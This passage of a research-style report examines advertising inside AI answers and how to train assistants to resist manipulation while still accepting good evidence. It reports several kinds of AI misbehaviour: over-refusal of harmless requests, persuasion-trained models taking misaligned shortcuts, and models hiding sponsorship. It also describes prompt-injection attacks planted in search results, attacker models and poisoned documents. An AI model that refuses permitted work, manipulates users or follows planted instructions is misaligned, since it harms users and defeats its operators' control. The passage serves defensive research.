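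Now suppose one in 20 people who see the ad buys a useless supplement for £20. Users then lose an average of £1 each time the ad appears. Counting that loss would turn the 70p gain into a 30p loss, but the ad would still win the auction.

The design protects users in other ways. Ads don't change the wording of the answer, and the platform can label them and screen them for false claims in advance. Xu and colleagues also surveyed 48 people, of whom 64.6% found ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2% found them acceptable. Many worried about hidden advertising.

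Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, let advertisements influence the text itself. For each segment of an answer, the system chooses between ads and ordinary "organic" content, such as a Wikipedia page, and the model writes from whatever it chose. Their basic welfare formula includes a term for the organic content:

Welfare = sum over ads of (relevance × click rate × value per click) + organic relevance × f(organic relevance)

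The function f gives the organic content a value that increases with its relevance. An ad qualifies only if it would raise total welfare, so its bid per click must be at least a scaled version of f divided by the ad's relevance. If scaled f is 50p, an ad with a relevance of 0.25 needs a bid of at least £2, and one with a relevance of 0.05 needs at least £10. A further penalty keeps high bids from moving the choice too far from one based on relevance alone.

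This keeps out irrelevant ads unless their sellers bid a lot. But the knee supplement would be highly relevant to a question about sore knees whether or not it worked. Han and Dai measure quality by how closely the answer resembles one without ads, so the user's interests count only indirectly. Neither formula includes what users gain or lose by buying the product.

Ji and colleagues include users' gains in their model of a single company that offers plans with different prices, quality and amounts of advertising. Ads can pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But the company may make its middle plans worse, which lets it charge more for the same ad-free service because the alternatives are less attractive. In some settings, a moderate limit on ads leaves consumers better off than either a ban or no limit. Competition between assistants could change these results,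 since dissatisfied subscribers could switch.

### What the authors of web pages lose

Most users would want an assistant to leave out the banner ads when it summarises the forum thread about sore knees, but those ads may pay for the forum. If the assistant's maker shows its own ad beside the answer, advertising money moves from the website that provided the information to the company that summarised it.

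Users benefit if honest websites can afford to operate, and paying those websites would serve users better than having assistants pass on their ads. Rijo reports in *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (2026) that Google began paying publishers in September 2026 based on how its AI answers use their content. Around the same time, two coalitions wrote to the European Commission about who can refuse AI systems access and whose content gets seen. A possible drawback of paying by use is that it rewards publishers for writing whatever assistants are most likely to pick up, as generative engine optimisation already does.

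### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Online shops also lose when software does the browsing, because people may not see the products and ads on their pages. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to *Tool or intruder* (2026), an analysis of the dispute by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the shop. Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

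In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals soon suspended the injunction, then threw it out on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The appeals court held that Perplexity's assistant is a tool and that its user is the one who accesses Amazon.

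The decision depended on how Comet works. As Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacted Amazon directly from Perplexity's servers. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

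Amazon also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. According to Rijo, the court considered this a claim about a worse shopping experience, not proof that Amazon had lost its customers' goodwill. The argument still matters to users, because an assistant that bypasses a shop's advertising can choose badly for them.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity's assistant, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case continues in the lower court. Amazon can still use its terms of service against shopping agents, an approach that Ropes & Gray note worked in an earlier dispute. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the same hacking law against hiQ, a company that collected data from its site, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found hiQ had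 breached its user agreement.

### What the law says about disclosure

American law already covers some hidden advertising in AI answers. Under a 2015 policy that Xu and colleagues quote, the Federal Trade Commission treats advertising as deceptive if it misleads people into believing it is independent or impartial. This policy would cover the disguised supplement review and any paid recommendation that an assistant presented as its own advice. In Maier and colleagues' test, when GPT-4o brought up a sponsored flight, it clearly disclosed the sponsorship only 29% of the time. A company that relied on such a model to disclose sponsorship would risk breaking the rules.

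The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans editorial content that hides a payment for promotion and search results that hide paid placement. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to label ads and identify who paid for them. But the Act's definition of a platform centres on services that publish what their users post, so it doesn't clearly cover a private conversation with an assistant.

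Disclosure rules make companies tell users who paid, but don't require the advice to be good. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels did little to make the chatbot less persuasive, so a company could obey these rules and still steer many of its users. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill from US Senator Edward Markey, would go further and ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to Ji and colleagues. OpenAI says it already doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, but it could change that policy without anyone's approval.

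## How can an assistant be trained to resist manipulation and still accept good evidence?

The supplement article could still fool an assistant that takes no advertising money. Whether it does depends largely on what the model learned in training about the text it reads. A model that had learned to believe web pages would accept the nine-in-ten figure, but one that had learned to ignore them would miss the trial summary too. Training therefore has to teach a model when to change its answer, which is much harder than teaching it to keep the same one.

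### Ranking instructions by their source

Researchers have made the most progress on commands. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were easy to hijack because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the instructions of the business running them. The OpenAI team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo further training (fine-tuning) on two kinds of example. In some, the instructions were compatible, such as requests to write a poem and to use Spanish, and the model learned to follow both. In others, the instructions conflicted.

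The researchers created conflicts in web searches by training an attacker model to write commands that confused the assistant, then inserting these into search results. They then trained the assistant to give the answer it would have given without the command. The trained model resisted attacks better on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack missing from its training. But it also refused or ignored harmless requests more often on two tests whose prompts resembled attacks.

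In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained the newer GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task has an instruction that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacker model writes messages meant to make the assistant break the instruction, sees which ones work, and revises them. The tasks are otherwise easy, so a low score usually means the model got its priorities wrong. A program does the scoring, so the model can't raise its score by fooling an AI judge.

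Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. However, when the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished assistant, the attacker's success rate gradually climbed, so this protection may weaken if attackers keep adapting.

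Other projects vary the number of ranks or the way a model applies them. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes rewarding a model during training for working out how instructions relate before it answers, but covers only two ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends training to five ranks, with data and tool outputs at the bottom. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models usually learn fewer than five fixed ranks, and it is unclear whether they can handle many more.

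In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) edit the values a model stores as it reads its prompt, so that higher-ranked text has more influence on the answer. This method requires no training. In controlled tests, it raised compliance with the higher-ranked instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%.

### Why ranking doesn't cover false claims

None of these methods teaches a model which claims to believe. Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a way to narrow down the answers a model may give. The model starts with every possible answer and goes through the parties from the highest rank to the lowest. If B is the set of answers still acceptable and C is the set that the next party's instructions allow, then:

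New B = the answers in both B and C, if there are any; otherwise B stays the same

An instruction that conflicts with higher-ranked ones therefore has no effect. But the supplement article contains no instructions, so a model could follow the hierarchy perfectly whether it answers "Yes, buy it" or "I found no evidence for this figure."

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides every message into an instruction part and a data part, and only the instruction part can compete with a higher-ranked instruction. The division depends on context, so the same email can be plain information in one conversation and imply in another that the assistant should send project details outside the company.

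The training method that Wallace and colleagues used for web pages can't simply be extended to claims. The user loses nothing when a model answers as if a malicious command weren't there. But if the model answered as if it had never read the supplement article, it would also ignore anything true in it, and the same training applied to the trial summary would teach it not to learn from evidence. AI developers have also tended to think of the problem as one of commands. The April 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed being misled by a third party as a risk, but its example was a website with hidden malicious instructions.

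### Rewarding a model for changing its mind

To learn from evidence, a model needs a reward for accepting good arguments as well as for resisting bad ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, created one from trivia questions with known answers. Two small models debated each question for up to four turns. At each turn, they produced several alternative replies. Some argued from logic, emotion or credibility, while others gave in easily or held firm. Each debate therefore became a tree of possible conversations, and the researchers scored every reply by where it led:

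Score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies that follow directly from it

Suppose a model has the right answer and its opponent argues for a wrong one. Holding firm scores 3 if two later replies also give the right answer, while giving in scores 0 if no later reply returns to it. When the model starts out wrong and its opponent is right, giving in usually scores higher. The training paired better replies with worse ones and taught models to prefer the better ones, using equal amounts of resisting and accepting.

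For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist or only to accept. These are the results for their largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters:

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a correct answer when challenged | Accepted a correct answer after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
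| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The model trained to resist did best on the misinformation test, but it hardly ever accepted a correction. It also kept fewer correct answers than the untrained model, probably because some of the training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. The balanced model was slightly easier to misinform than the model trained to resist, but much more useful. When someone asked "Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%.

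Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then studied how a smaller balanced model decided whether to switch answers. They could predict its choice 96% of the time, almost entirely from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. Judging answers this way works for trivia because a model has often seen the right answer in training and can recognise it when somebody else suggests it. It would work badly for an obscure knee supplement, where the model might accept a false claim that sounds plausible and reject a surprising result from a good new trial.

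The method has only been shown to work on questions with short, definite answers, and the arguments came from other models in a debate, not from web pages. An article can also mislead without giving a wrong answer for the assistant to resist, for example by citing three favourable trials and omitting five unfavourable ones.

### Training from written principles

When there is no answer key, developers can train a model with written principles. In Anthropic's original constitutional AI method, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a list of principles, then learned from the rewritten answers. A model also compared pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human ratings in the reward. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through the company's written rules before it answers.

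In the knee-pain example, a principle might be that the assistant should not present a seller's claims as its own findings. A judge model would then score "I found no support for the nine-in-ten figure" higher than an answer that repeats the figure. But the judge has to recognise which claims come from a seller. If it sees only the disguised review and the two answers, it may also mistake the seller's claims for independent evidence, and the training would reinforce the mistake. A judge with access to the trial data and the record of who paid for the review would give a more reliable reward.

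OpenAI wants models to learn why its principles matter, so they can judge cases its rules don't address. For example, a rule to flag undisclosed advertising would cover the disguised review but not an article by a sincere enthusiast who left out the five poor trials. The reason for the rule is that users can't weigh evidence they never see, and a model that understood this might handle both cases.

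Training an assistant to resist manipulation and still accept good evidence is mostly an aim so far. Newsroom America reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was exploring new training methods and would share results later. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) compares the new approach to Anthropic's constitutional AI, but Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between the companies has, if anything, widened. OpenAI's Spec still consists of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue.

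An assistant trained on these principles will probably not always follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The company says deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution. For instance, a model might learn to reject the supplement article because it has too many exclamation marks, and then believe the manufacturer's next article because it is written in the sober style of a hospital.

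OpenAI has released a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Newer models comply better, though OpenAI notes that the comparison slightly favours them because it measures older models against more recent rules. Because the tests include so few examples per rule, they are more useful for finding neglected rules than for showing whether a model can handle many kinds of persuasive page.

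### Checking claims before answering

However good its training, a model can't know from memory whether a claim published last week is true. Schlichtkrull therefore proposes that assistants borrow five steps from automated fact-checking, the use of software to do the work of human fact-checkers. Applied to the supplement article, they would look like this:

1. Choose which claims to check. The nine-in-ten figure could decide the purchase, while the supplement's flavour probably couldn't.
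2. Search for evidence on both sides, including existing fact-checks, since misleading claims often recur.
3. Investigate the source, such as who publishes the article and how reliable they have been.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a clear policy for cases where evidence is missing or contradictory.
5. Explain the decision to the user in terms that are easy to understand.

Schlichtkrull tested a simplified version by giving the 19 models extra information about the planted documents. Without it, the models included nearly 90% of the documents in their summaries. Adding a sentence that refuted the document lowered the average to 39%, adding a critical note on the source lowered it to 15%, and adding both lowered it to under 5%.

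Models differed in how well they used the refutations. The smallest Llama 3.1 model included 3.3% of the documents after reading a refutation, while Cohere's Command R+ still included 76.7%. Looking up evidence is therefore not enough for some models, which may need training to act on what they find.

Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and source notes, so the models never had to find them. A real assistant would have to, and Schlichtkrull cites 2024 results in which the best fact-checking systems correctly verified only 60–65% of real-world claims. Current systems may do better, but attackers can also plant false evidence where a fact-checker will look. Because the source notes had such a strong effect, a competitor's false accusation might also lead an assistant to drop an honest page. An experiment with only planted documents can't measure how often this would happen.

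*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a search system that ranks pages by how reliable their sources are and how closely they match the question. The test used labels that already identified the less credible types of source. This ranking would help with a page from a manufacturer's own shop, but not with an advertisement labelled as an independent review.

*ReliableRAG* (2026) presents a system that uses credibility scores for documents. Researchers tested it by planting three documents that supported the same wrong answer to each question. In one version, they gave Wikipedia text a score of 10 and the planted text a 1, which shows the best the system could do if something else had already spotted the fakes. In a more realistic version, a model had to assign the scores. Even good scores don't guarantee a good answer. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain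 of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cautions that assessing documents can reduce exposure to misleading evidence without making the answer reliable.

An assistant can also check where a claim came from, so that it doesn't count copies of one press release as separate sources. A claim's origin is harder to fake than its style, and filters that judged planted comments by their fluency have failed. For charity appeals, Schlichtkrull recommends the US Federal Trade Commission's advice to donors, which is to find out who is behind the campaign and search for other uses of its photographs. Current fact-checking systems are weak at both.

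### One training example in four versions

A maker could combine these ideas by training a model on several versions of the same page. In an invented example, a user asks whether to buy the supplement, and the assistant reads a page about a trial in which it reduced pain by 2 points more than a dummy pill did, on a 100-point scale. A second version reports the same result but warns that a damaged joint "will not wait" and urges readers to order tonight. Two more versions, one plain and one pushy, report a 20-point advantage over the dummy pill. After reading each version, the assistant rates from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend the supplement.

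Reward = change due to facts (at most 40) − change due to wording

The change due to facts is how much the rating rises, on average, when the result improves from 2 points to 20. The change due to wording is the average difference between the plain and pushy versions, in either direction. Four assistants might get these results:

| Assistant's behaviour | 2 points, plain | 2 points, pushy | 20 points, plain | 20 points, pushy | Reward |
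|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the page | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Gives in to pressure | 30 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Rejects pushy pages | 30 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Follows the facts | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 40 − 0 = 40 |

If the exercise had only the two versions with the 2-point result, the assistant that ignores the page would do as well as the one that follows the facts. The limit of 40 keeps the assistant from earning more by exaggerating the difference.

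The exercise assumes that a page's wording isn't evidence about the facts, which isn't always true. A seller who invents urgency may also invent trial results, so a sensible reader might trust a pushy page less. To avoid penalizing that caution, the training example should make clear that the assistant has confirmed the result in an independent record of the trial. The reward should also depend only on the recommendation, so the assistant can still mention the pressure in its answer.

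Whoever writes the pushy version may also accidentally add evidence, such as a claim about thousands of satisfied customers. Someone would have to check that the two versions contain the same facts.

A program could calculate this reward, as in Guo and colleagues' training, and an attacker model could search for the wording that shifts the recommendation most. Guo and colleagues' data already includes harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing one counts as a failure. These examples teach a model to distinguish real conflicts from apparent ones, but they don't test whether it weighs evidence well.

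The assistant might also learn to keep its rating steady while its answer to the user becomes more urgent, so developers would need to test its final answers on people, for example by measuring the pass-through ratio.

### The trouble with rewarding user approval

Many developers also train models on which answers people prefer. Like using satisfaction scores, this can reward a model for repeating the nine-in-ten figure. Users choose an answer before trying the supplement, and most haven't seen the article, so their preference is weak evidence of which answer serves them better.

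Asking users for ratings a month later would help less than one might expect, because people tend to look for a remedy when their pain is at its worst, and many would feel better a month later without one. They might then give a high rating to an assistant that recommended a useless supplement. Raters who can see the article and the trial data would give better feedback, though hiring them costs more than collecting thumbs-up ratings from users.

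After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to be harder to hijack, its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and its win rate against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%. A company that looked only at these two numbers would have kept the less secure model. The preference score measures response style, so its fall doesn't show that users like manipulated answers.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained to persuade, with a reward that depended only on getting agreement, found effective but misaligned shortcuts. The training could also make them worse at detecting fabricated claims, which is worrying for an assistant that has to judge web pages as well as talk to users.

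The researchers tried to prevent this by first showing the models good examples. They set aside 200 of their 1,121 cases for demonstrations, kept only demonstrations that used no misaligned strategies, and trained on the other 921 cases by reinforcement learning. The benefit faded during this training as the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations still behaved better than models trained without demonstrations. Approval and agreement are different but often go together, and if the result carries over, a maker can't fix a bad reward just by starting with honest examples.

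In a passage of its new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases users didn't fully anticipate. The user with knee pain, for example, asked about a supplement without anticipating a disguised advertisement.

### How to detect over-suspicion

An assistant trained to resist manipulation can also learn to reject honest pages. For example, a genuine recall notice might tell people to stop taking a supplement immediately because a batch contains a dangerous contaminant. The notice is urgent and frightening, and it may be the most important page the user could read, but an assistant that had learned to distrust urgency might leave it out.

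An assistant that refuses unnecessarily can score higher on tests that contain only attacks. When Guo and colleagues removed the examples designed to prevent unnecessary refusals, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

They detect over-refusal by changing a task so that the conflict disappears, for example by telling the model that it may reveal the PIN. A model that still refuses is reacting to the topic. Researchers could do the same for claims by correcting the false figure on a page that the assistant rightly rejects, then checking whether the assistant accepts the true one. These tests should use topics and tactics that were missing from training. Guo and colleagues' retrained model improved from 79% to 100% on harmless tasks resembling its training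 data, but went from 91% to 90% on harmless tasks from another source.

Pages from new organisations are another useful test, because there is little evidence about them. Schlichtkrull points out that donations to disaster charities usually peak immediately after a disaster, before reliable evidence about a new charity has appeared online. An assistant that rejected every unfamiliar charity would stop some fraud but also keep money from honest local groups. It can instead tell the user that it could not confirm who runs the appeal and suggest an established charity.

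Over-suspicion is harder to notice in everyday use than gullibility. A user who buys a useless supplement may complain, but one who never hears about a good treatment doesn't know anything is missing. Developers could record the pages an assistant rejected and have people check a random sample. They should also look for assistants that mention every page but add "I could not verify this" to all of them, since users would soon learn to ignore the phrase.

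The sample should include many kinds of authors, because an assistant may be fair on average and still treat some groups unfairly. Schlichtkrull cites research showing that journalists rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women. This bias has probably entered the data used to train fact-checking systems. Makers can test for it by changing only the author's name on a page and checking whether the assistant still accepts the page's claims.
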